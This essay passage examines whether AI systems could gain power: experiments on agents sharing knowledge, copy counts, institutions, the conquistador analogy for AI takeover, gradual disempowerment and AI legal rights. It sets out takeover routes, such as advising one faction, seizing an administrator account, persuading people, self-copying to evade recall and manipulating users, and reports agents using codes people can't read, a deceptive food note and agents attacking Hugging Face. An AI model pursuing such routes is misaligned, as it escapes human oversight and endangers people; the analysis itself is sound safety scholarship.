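The human evidence is most useful for AI systems that are only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people. Intelligence alone should give such a system roughly the influence of a brilliant employee, and less if nobody trusts it or lets it hold money. The cleverest people don't rule everyone else, so there is no particular reason to expect a takeover when AI passes their level. This holds even if the system is ambitious, as the managers studied by Adams and colleagues were. But the human evidence doesn't cover advantages other than intelligence, such as working much faster or running as thousands of copies.

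The studies of income, companies and parliaments all compare people with other people, so they don't show whether a vastly more intelligent system would also have only a modest advantage. Their results would have been the same whether or not such a system could take over the world.

Even a slight lead might bring great power in some fields. Grace imagines ranking mathematical problems by difficulty, where several people can solve a problem at level nine but nobody can solve one at level ten. The first AI system to solve a level-ten problem would be only a little better than the best mathematician, but it would have done something humanity could not. In most of mathematics, that would bring mostly prestige. But if the problem were how to break the encryption that protects banks and armies, solving it could bring a great deal of power.

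## Can populations of AI systems accumulate knowledge and work together?

A company that trains a brilliant AI model can run thousands of copies of it, which it can't do with a brilliant employee. People became powerful by accumulating knowledge across many connected minds, so it matters whether AI systems can do that too.

### What a model inherits

Developers train a model on more text than a person could read in a lifetime, including textbooks, repair manuals, computer code and long arguments about which of this material is wrong.

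But people also know things they have never put into words. In an endnote to *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He thinks know-how can't be fully turned into statements, so a machine that had read every book would still lack some of it. The machine could learn the rest, but only by practising with a suitable body.

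Organisations also have unwritten knowledge, such as what chip factory staff know about the quirks of their equipment. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, note that firms write down some of this know-how so that new employees can learn it. A model can learn the written part too if the firm shares the documents, but it can't learn the rest by reading. These gaps matter most for making and repairing things, and they may shrink as people record their chores and repairs to train robots.

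Gao and colleagues cite studies showing that a model may be able to recall a fact stored in its weights in only one direction. For example, it might correctly name a person's mother but fail to name the child when asked about the mother. Such facts can also be hard to correct without affecting other facts.

### Has AI already had its cultural leap?

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that outpaces safety methods. They often point to the human past, when abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then extremely fast. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

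Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry over. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes even if it kept only one part in 10,000 of what people learned.

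AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model and train it on what people already know. They don't train millions of tiny models, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design. Pope therefore concludes that no small change could bring a comparable gain by saving learning that is now discarded. He thinks AI could still improve very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expects a less abrupt jump than the human one.

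Critics of Pope's essay doubted its history. Animals pass on a good deal without genes, through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do it, and these neurons seem to support imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, something else must have started the human leap. It might have been a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, and AI systems might stumble on something equally important. Pope's argument still holds if human culture is the only kind that can keep growing, as Morgan and Feldman think, but that wouldn't explain what removed the limit on its growth.

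Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one event in human history is no reason to ignore evolution altogether. By that standard, he thinks, people would have to discard most historical comparisons. Pope answered that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that we can learn nothing about one from the other. Pope is right in principle, but he needs to know what caused the human leap before he can rule out the same cause in AI, and the dispute about animals suggests that nobody knows this well enough.

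The most important objection is that AI systems have trouble keeping and sharing what they learn after training. A user can teach a chatbot something new and find that the chatbot has lost it in the next conversation. Gao and colleagues list three places where an agent can store what it learns. It may go into the weights, where nobody can read it or move it to a different model. It may stay in the context window, the text a model can consider at one time, and vanish when the session ends. Or it may go into a memory store, which usually belongs to a single system.

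In this respect, working agents resemble Pope's animals more than his humans. Developers can recover some of what agents learn by training later models on records of their work. But agents now do a great deal of work, and a much better way of sharing what they learn from it could still bring the kind of jump that Pope thought was no longer available to AI.

### Eight agents and a short note

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much agents lose when they pass on what they have learned. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player must work out that two of the lamps display the right dial settings, and that one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it.

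The layout changed from game to game, so only the rules were worth passing on, and they always fit into 300 characters, or about 50 words. The weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of games with a note written by the games' designer, and in 0.6% without a note.

Liu then compared a chain of eight agents, each of which played one game and left a 300-character note for the next, with a single agent that played eight games and remembered everything. The table gives average scores out of 5 for four of the six models. The scores for the chain and the single agent cover the last four games.

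| Model | No information | Chain of eight agents | One agent with full memory | Designer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gains from experience, and for most of the models, a chain of eight agents ended at about the level a single agent had reached after four games.

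To find the cause, Liu took the ten games in which a model lost most and changed what the agents could read. Fresh agents that received the complete record of earlier games did about as well as the single agent, so replacing the agent did no harm. In another version, each player still got only 300 characters, but the agent writing the note could consult the complete record. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.47, compared with 4.24 for the single agent, which recovered 70% of the loss. The same change recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. So for the stronger models, most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries.

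GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a correct fact in the next note 89% of the time, but it supplied a missing fact only 14% of the time. A player can discover some rules only by comparing several games. An agent that had played once didn't know which odd details mattered, so it left them out, and its successor had nothing to compare. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference, but longer notes helped, probably because they had room for observations that no agent yet understood.

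Liu's agents passed on conclusions, so anything they hadn't worked out was lost. People who prepare bitter manioc preserve this kind of knowledge by copying steps without knowing their purpose.

An agent can remedy these losses by reading the complete record of what an earlier agent saw and did, which people mostly can't do. But reading the record takes more computation as it grows, and Liu's games lasted at most 60 moves. Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be the same size in real work. The chain also had only one learner per generation, so learners couldn't choose the best of several notes. In Henrich's model of human culture, improvement depends on such choices.

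### Private languages

Agents can also pass on conventions they have invented. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to treat a cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other had the treatment manual. Every character they sent used up a second of the patient's time.

With plenty of time, the agents wrote English. When they had only 150 characters and could discuss their performance between rounds, they often invented codes. For example, two GPT-5.4 agents wrote "@L12gA" for a treatment that involved sounding a gentle tone near all six faces of the cube for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The codes had something like grammar, in that agents could often understand new combinations of familiar parts. Most pairs still failed under the tight limit.

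After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent treating the alien with a newcomer. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on what the codes meant. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and they asked about symbols they didn't understand. Some codes were easier to learn than others. One GPT-5.4 team went from 85% success with its original members to 97% with a newcomer, while a team using Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 94% to 55%. Llama 3.3, an older and weaker model that never invented a code, learned some of the codes Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented.

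Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the experiment, like the one with bumblebees, didn't test whether later learners improved on what they received. The codes show that agents can cooperate through messages that people can't easily read, even when the agents have no reason to hide anything.

### Long chains of notes

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin let agents build on each other's work for much longer. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 agents start on a grid of 2,500 squares, where they must find food or die. They can have offspring, share or steal energy, and send messages. No agent lives for more than 100 time steps, but a run can last 3,000. Agents can also leave written notes, which others can read, edit or destroy after the writer dies.

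The agents used these notes to record where food was, propose rules for sharing energy and assign jobs. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, in an attempt to keep the area for itself. A separate AI model traced which notes drew on earlier ones. In the main version of the experiment, the longest chain, in which each note drew on the one before it, averaged 175 notes.

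However, the same analysis rated most notes as containing nothing new, and only about 0.4% scored medium or high for novelty. A note can descend from 174 others and only repeat a reminder to update the food log, so a long ancestry doesn't by itself show that knowledge is accumulating.

The notes didn't help the population last longer either. Populations whose agents could write notes but not read them survived for 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version. The *TerraLingua* team suggests that agents with less to read had an easier task. Being able to read notes did make agents divide up work more and behave less aggressively. But cumulative culture in Mesoudi and Thornton's sense requires repeated improvements in performance, and survival is the most obvious measure of performance in a world where agents starve.

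### Learning from checked answers

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) found clearer improvement. Four small models from different developers tried to solve problems, mainly in mathematics. A solution entered their shared memory only if every other model judged it correct. The models also ranked the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity. Zhuang then trained all four models on the best solutions and repeated the process with problems matched to their new ability.

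Over several rounds, the models' average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. The models also did better than others that had learned only from their own solutions.

| Version of the system | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Models before the experiment | 41.5 |
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the accepted solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

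When their work wasn't checked, the models ended up worse than they had started, presumably because they learned each other's mistakes. A population of AI systems can retain errors as easily as discoveries, so it needs some way to tell them apart. That is easier in mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, than in politics or business strategy.

Zhuang's models were catching up with larger ones, so they added nothing to human knowledge. Other AI systems have added to it, as when GPT-6.2 designed new proteins that bound to their targets. But people chose the problem, tested the proteins and published the results. None of these experiments shows a population of agents adding to human knowledge over many generations without such help.

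### Exact copies

Copying an AI model's weights loses nothing, whereas an agent that writes a note loses a good deal. Henrich designed his model of skill loss for people and didn't apply it to AI, but we can use it to see what happens when copying is exact. In his model, a population keeps a skill if it has more than e^(α/β − 0.577) learners, where α is the typical loss in copying and β is how much learners vary. If copying is perfect, α is zero and the threshold falls to e^(−0.577), or about 0.56. Since this is less than one, a single copy on a disk is enough to preserve the skill.

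Perfect copies don't vary, though, so β is also zero. The formula for the threshold is then undefined, and average skill stays the same from one generation to the next, however many copies there are.

To improve on the original, a developer has to make the copies different, for example by training them further on different problems. Most of the changes might be useless or harmful, but the developer still has the original and can discard the failures and copy the best version exactly. In the model, that means β is positive while α stays at zero. With 4,000 learners and β at 1, average skill would rise by 8.87 per generation, compared with 1.87 in the earlier example of a hard human skill, where α is 7.

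These figures apply only to knowledge in the weights. Anything an agent learns while working has to reach other agents through notes, records or further training. Notes lose information, long records take time to read, and training can damage a model's existing knowledge.

### How many copies, and how fast?

Li and Bye (2026), who write for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They based this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. At the higher end, agents would outnumber workers in the United States, though delays in building data centres could push this back.

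Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

All such estimates depend heavily on what counts as one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company could deploy about 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI adds that digital workers can't replace humans in every job, because AI still can't do some tasks, however much computing power it has.

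Speed is a separate advantage. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that the time this takes depends on the slower of two steps, doing the calculations or moving the data. Operators process requests from many copies together, so they can often run more copies by letting each one run more slowly.

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a set of forecasts about superhuman AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency and systems much smarter than today's. Faster thinking would also do little to speed up laboratory work, such as GPT-5's search for a cheaper way to make protein.

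### Can so many copies work together?

Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. Even very fast agents couldn't all consult each other, so they would need teams, shared records and some way to settle disagreements, as people do. Having fewer connections may even help them innovate. *TerraLingua* cites research in which groups of language models, much like human groups, innovated most when each member could communicate with only some of the others.

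These experiments are far too small to show how a million agents would work together. Two agents shared each task in GlossoGen, and Zhuang used four models. According to an analysis Liu cites, a large share of failures in multi-agent systems came from information that agents lost or misread when passing work along. But large groups of agents can already pursue some common goals, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An attack on computer systems is easier to divide than most human enterprises, because many agents can search for weaknesses separately and only one needs to find a way in.

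Copies of an AI system have an advantage over human colleagues because they share the same training and don't have to learn each other's methods. Whether they would also share a purpose depends partly on who owns them and what instructions they receive.

### Do copies think too much alike?

A group gains less from having many members if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If three reviewers work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they are copies that always overlook the same errors, they will still miss it 20% of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

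Real copies fall in between, because models choose their words partly at random and copies can work from different information. In GlossoGen, separate pairs of agents running the same model invented quite different codes. But Zhuang found that a mixed group of models improved faster and further than groups of similar models. The weaker models gained most from the mixture, and the stronger ones did not get worse.

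Giving copies different characters may not be enough. Most agents in *TerraLingua* had randomly assigned personality traits, such as openness or dominance, but their notes were no more complex on average than those of agents without assigned traits. Even different models can share weaknesses. In Liu's games, the two strongest models tended to lose information in the same places, with a correlation of 0.60 between their losses. Both came from OpenAI, so models from separate companies might differ more.

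### Would AI have a reason to value human variety?

Levy accepts that AI systems could develop a cumulative culture of their own and come to know more than we do, but he thinks the value of variety gives people some protection. He argues that a culture works better when its members disagree. Scientists are often poor judges of their own theories because they look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. They are much better at finding faults in a rival's theory, so a community with several rival theories can make progress even though its members are biased. A population of similar machines might lack rival theories and drift into groupthink.

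AI systems that wanted to learn would therefore have a reason to keep people around, in good enough conditions to think for themselves. Levy adds that useful inventions tend to spread even between hostile groups, so people could also learn from the machines and might not fall far behind.

He admits that AI systems might be able to simulate the variety they need, but thinks it may be more efficient to use the variety that already exists. Zhuang's experiment counts against his argument, because it got the benefits of a mixed group by combining four AI models without any people. Developers can also train models on different data or for different purposes. Human minds probably differ from all of these models in useful ways, but AI systems would have a reason to leave people the land and energy they use only if they valued that extra variety more than other uses of those resources.

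Human opinions would also become less useful if AI systems moved far ahead of people. Levy cites evidence that even ignorant dissent can improve a group's decisions, but he agrees that people would be more valuable if they kept up. People would find it harder to learn from AI systems that recorded their discoveries in something like the codes the GlossoGen agents invented.

Even if Levy is right that human variety is valuable, that would give AI systems a reason to consult people but not to obey them. They also wouldn't necessarily need all eight billion of us, since a few thousand people with varied backgrounds might supply most of the useful disagreement.

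## How do institutions grant or withhold power, from people and from AI?

Whether people follow someone's instructions usually depends more on that person's position than on their intelligence. When a company's board dismisses its chief executive, employees stop taking her orders, although she is as intelligent as before. Her power came from institutions, in this case the company's rules and the law behind them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize for Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, also counts informal constraints as institutions, so customs matter as well as laws.

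### How can strangers rely on each other?

Suppose a buyer in Lagos wants a machine part from a seller in Osaka whom she has never met. The part is worth $100 to her and costs the seller $60 to make, and they agree on a price of $80. If both keep the bargain, each gains $20. But once she has paid, the seller could keep her $80 and send nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't pay, and the trade they both wanted doesn't happen.

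A court can make the trade possible even if the buyer and seller don't know or like each other. If it catches a cheat with probability p and imposes a penalty of F dollars, cheating brings the seller 80 − pF dollars on average, while honesty brings $20. The seller therefore earns more by being honest whenever pF is more than 60. If the court catches half of all cheats, any penalty above $120 is enough.

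Shared standards help in a similar way, though not always fairly. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into grades so that people could buy it without seeing it. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad until the mixture barely qualified for a higher price. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system.

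Firms let one person direct many others. If every manager directs ten people, a chief executive with four layers of staff below her directs 11,110 of them, and nobody has to deal regularly with more than 11 colleagues. Her staff obey because she can stop their pay and because each expects the others to obey. Without that expectation, formal authority has little force. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days.

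### Two Koreas

In 1945 American and Soviet forces divided Korea along a line of latitude. Koreans on both sides had the same ancestry, language and history, and the North had most of the heavy industry. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) treats the division as close to an experiment on institutions. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per head in the North was 1.87 million won (about $1,300) in 2025, or 3.6% of the figure for the South (The Korea Times, 2026).

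Intelligence can't plausibly explain the economic gap between North and South Korea, because the two are halves of one people and the gap opened within a lifetime. Foreign aid, trade sanctions and the North's military spending explain some of it, though the sanctions and military spending are partly consequences of how the North is governed. It is harder to say which institutions made the difference. Johnson (2025), in *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, compares the two countries on an index that averages corruption, the rule of law and government accountability, and finds an impressive improvement in the South in recent decades. But the South's economy was already growing fast under military rulers in the 1960s and 1970s, so democracy can't have started that growth.

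Institutions also determine who holds power within a country. Kim Jong Un commands nuclear weapons and an army of about a million, although North Korea's national income is less than 2% of South Korea's. A South Korean president leads a far richer country but has much less personal power. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted against it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

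### A few hundred Spaniards

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how outsiders can take over institutions that other people built. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasts, used them to argue that an AI system might not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take control.

Kokotajlo recounts that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage and for a time governed through him. In 1521 he attacked the capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were at most a little over 1% of his army. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the ruler Atahualpa, and gave orders through him and later through puppet rulers. Kokotajlo also describes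 how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and the help of local allies.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were necessary but not sufficient for Cortés to conquer Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered it if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He credits the Europeans with more diplomatic and strategic cunning, which he attributes to experience. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so an invader can start with a small force. An AI system might likewise begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as its real ruler.

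Historians support much of this, but they give the allies a larger role. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), says the Aztecs could not have been defeated without these allies. The people of Tlaxcala, who had kept the Aztecs out for decades, supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

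The allies misjudged what would come afterwards. Carballo explains that a victorious Mesoamerican city normally taxed the cities it beat and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's leaders had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed, though they did negotiate some autonomy. Their mistake is perhaps the most useful part of the story for thinking about AI, because their bargain was reasonable by the standards they knew, but their partner didn't share those standards.

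In Peru, the Spaniards took over the top of an existing hierarchy. In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, Covey (2019) stresses that Pizarro won by ambushing the Inca ruler Atahualpa during diplomatic talks. Atahualpa came with an unarmed escort that sang and swept the road before him. After his capture he continued to hold court, and his subjects filled a large room with gold and two more with silver because he told them to. The Spaniards executed him anyway and chose an Inca prince to replace him. In *Inca Apocalypse*, a review of Covey's book of the same name, Mumford (2022) describes the conquest as grafting Andean institutions onto a Catholic monarchy. The invaders couldn't speak the local languages, so they relied on local nobles and the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

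Covey's account also suggests that Pizarro, who couldn't read, had inherited a trick that worked. Spaniards knew from old ballads about ransoming a noble captive, and Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525 and the pope in 1527. The conquests are poor evidence for what superior intelligence can do, since nobody has shown that the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they defeated. They are better evidence that a modest lead in weapons and experience can win control of a much larger society, if that society is divided and its institutions can carry the invader's orders.

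### Disease, luck and the expeditions that failed

Disease helped Europeans conquer, but the evidence in the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* suggests that it mattered less than many writers think. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler, which left the city with an inexperienced successor a few months before it fell. An epidemic, though perhaps not smallpox, also killed an Inca ruler and helped to start a civil war. But smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and he still had to fight a three-month siege. In 1536, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco held out for a year against more than 100,000 Incas. The Portuguese had no advantage from disease in Asia, where people had long lived with the same infections.

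Luck is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument. In his post, he denies that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes. *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) includes a passage from Restall's book saying that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Restall names disease, native disunity and steel swords as the main causes of Spanish success, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Kokotajlo later said in his talk that perhaps six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, but that they had found no other great empire to conquer.

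One of the failed conquests Restall describes is the early attempt to take Yucatán, where the Maya lived in many separate states. There was no emperor to kidnap, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. A centralised empire had more soldiers, but it may have been easier to take over because millions of people would follow orders from a single office. Today's equivalent might be the administrator account of a large organisation, since every other part of the system accepts instructions from whoever controls it.

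### What AI systems can't own

An AI system today has no such office. It can't vote or own property, and nobody has to pay it. Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that these limits would matter even if AI systems became somewhat smarter than people. A smart person can sell their work, keep the wages, and so gain a larger share of what society can do. An AI system's work is likely to be for sale too, but the money goes to its owner. If the system writes better advertisements, the company that runs it gets richer, while the system gains only whatever influence it can slip into the text.

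Distrust would also limit the power of AI agents. Nobody can yet check an AI system's aims reliably, so an employer might prefer a person using AI tools to an independent agent, even if the agent would do the job slightly better. Grace expects distrust to matter less as the agent's advantage grows. She also thinks a persuasive system might get around the barriers by convincing people that it belongs to an oppressed minority, so that they willingly give it power.

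Someone can have great power without legal rights, though. Many Ottoman grand viziers, the sultan's chief ministers, were legally his slaves. One of them, Ibrahim Pasha, ran much of the empire for Suleiman the Magnificent from 1523, but his power depended on Suleiman, who had him strangled in 1536. Fund managers also control money they don't own. So AI systems' lack of property protects people only while the owners of the assets these systems control pay attention and can still take back that control.

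Grace also compares AI systems with corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. The usual argument about AI seems to predict that corporations will take over the world, but they haven't. She mentions the possible reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. History only partly supports her comparison, because the British state took about a century to rein in the East India Company. The company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, after his army commander agreed to change sides. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the British government didn't take over its Indian territories until 1858.

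### Capability without permission

The distinction between capability and power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue there, and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that a more capable model affects society only after several steps. A company has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change to accommodate it. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment has existed for years.

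They conclude that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. A hospital can refuse to let an agent prescribe drugs, however much the agent knows about medicine. Their original essay recommends familiar controls, such as monitoring, emergency cut-offs, and giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

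Events in June 2026, described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), fit their view. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

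For 19 days, two of the most capable AI models in the world had hardly any customers, though their weights hadn't changed. The withdrawal worked because a single company held the weights and obeyed the law. A government could not so easily recall a model whose weights anybody can download, or one that had secretly copied itself to other computers. It would also hesitate longer to recall a model that hospitals, banks and the army depended on.

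Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly a recommendation, as the words "and should be" indicate. The two show that people can keep a capable system from having much power, but whether people will do so depends on what they stand to gain by giving it more power.

### Could AI replace officials?

Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, study what happens when AI enters an existing institution. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large social effects but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those effects might be. He and Shalizi treat AI as a "social technology" that, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy, reorganises relations among people.

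Prices, census categories and language models all work by simplifying. A price or census category leaves out most of what is true about the goods or people it describes, which lets millions of strangers coordinate. A language model simplifies an enormous body of writing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi ask what each simplification discards and who gains or loses by it.

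Some people hope, and others fear, that AI agents will replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Dean Ball, who went on to draft the Trump administration's plan for AI, imagined managers saying "jump" and millions of agents asking "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than follow orders. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could settle how much of one to give up for the other. Officials at every level make smaller choices of this kind. Agents may also be bad at noticing unusual cases that don't fit a policy, because developers train models to do well on average.

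AI would not end office politics either. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial leaders by figures such as economic growth, so provincial leaders have learned to manipulate them. If the senior officials switch to reports written by AI, their subordinates can tailor the documents the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies that use AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

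This argument is a good one against perfect obedience, but a weaker one against AI holding power. An AI agent can't calculate the right balance between tanks and tractors, but neither can human officials. They choose one, and an agent could too. An agent doing the War Production Board's job would be making political decisions, whether or not anyone had meant to give it that authority.

Replacing officials with AI agents would also remove people who can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler whose police and clerks were AI agents would face fewer such refusals if the agents obeyed. AI would then increase the power that institutions give the ruler.

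### Power that people hand over

An AI system could gain influence without taking anything by force. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann describe one route in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). People use AI assistants for advice, come to rely on them, and give them more important tasks and decisions, including how to design the next generation of AI. The assistants might manipulate their users or give them slanted information. Eventually they could effectively control large companies while people remained formally in charge.

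Each step in handing decisions to an AI system would look sensible at the time. Suppose a manager overrules the system's advice and turns out to be wrong more often than right. She will overrule it less, and her employer may start asking her to justify it when she does. After some years she may no longer know enough to judge the advice. A competitor that lets its system decide without waiting for a manager will also be faster. All of this could happen even if the system is not trustworthy on the rare decisions that most affect its own power.

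AI companies argued in public about such delegation in November 2026. "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

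In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

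Both sides were talking about their own products and had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them will do. Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to officials' work. Deciding one disability benefit claim is a task, but an agent that decides every claim in the country, including those the law leaves unclear, is doing a good deal of governing.

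### Could institutions stop serving people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, leave or refuse. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions lose much of their practical reason to look after people. People may still have votes and laws, but they are less able to back them up by refusing to cooperate.

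The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people might lobby for rules that suit automated business, and pay for AI-made media that makes those rules seem natural. Voters who get their information from that media might then elect governments that loosen the rules further. Any company or government that held back alone would fall behind its competitors.

Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that depend less on their people. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its people, and many political scientists think it therefore has less need to listen to them. They disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway, which was already a firm democracy when it found oil, has remained one. North Korea has lasted for generations while serving most of its people badly, even though it still needs their labour. A state that didn't need that labour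 would have even less to fear from their discontent.

Retired people do little paid work, but in most democracies they have considerable political power because they vote in large numbers and own a lot of property. So people might stop working and still keep control through shares, pensions and votes. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and who pay the taxes and do the policing that keep the system going. Nobody knows whether property and votes would protect a whole population whose work was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real dependence on people's work, but they haven't shown that institutions would fail without it, or how soon.

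### Should AI systems have legal rights?

Grace's barriers may keep AI systems weak, but they also leave them with nothing to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, but not the right to vote. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

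Salib and Goldstein start with an AI system whose goals conflict with ours and which people could shut down or retrain at any time. Each side has a reason to strike first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers (higher is better).

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3 each | people 0, AI 4 |
| People attack | people 4, AI 0 | 1 each |

Each side gets one more point by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the peace.

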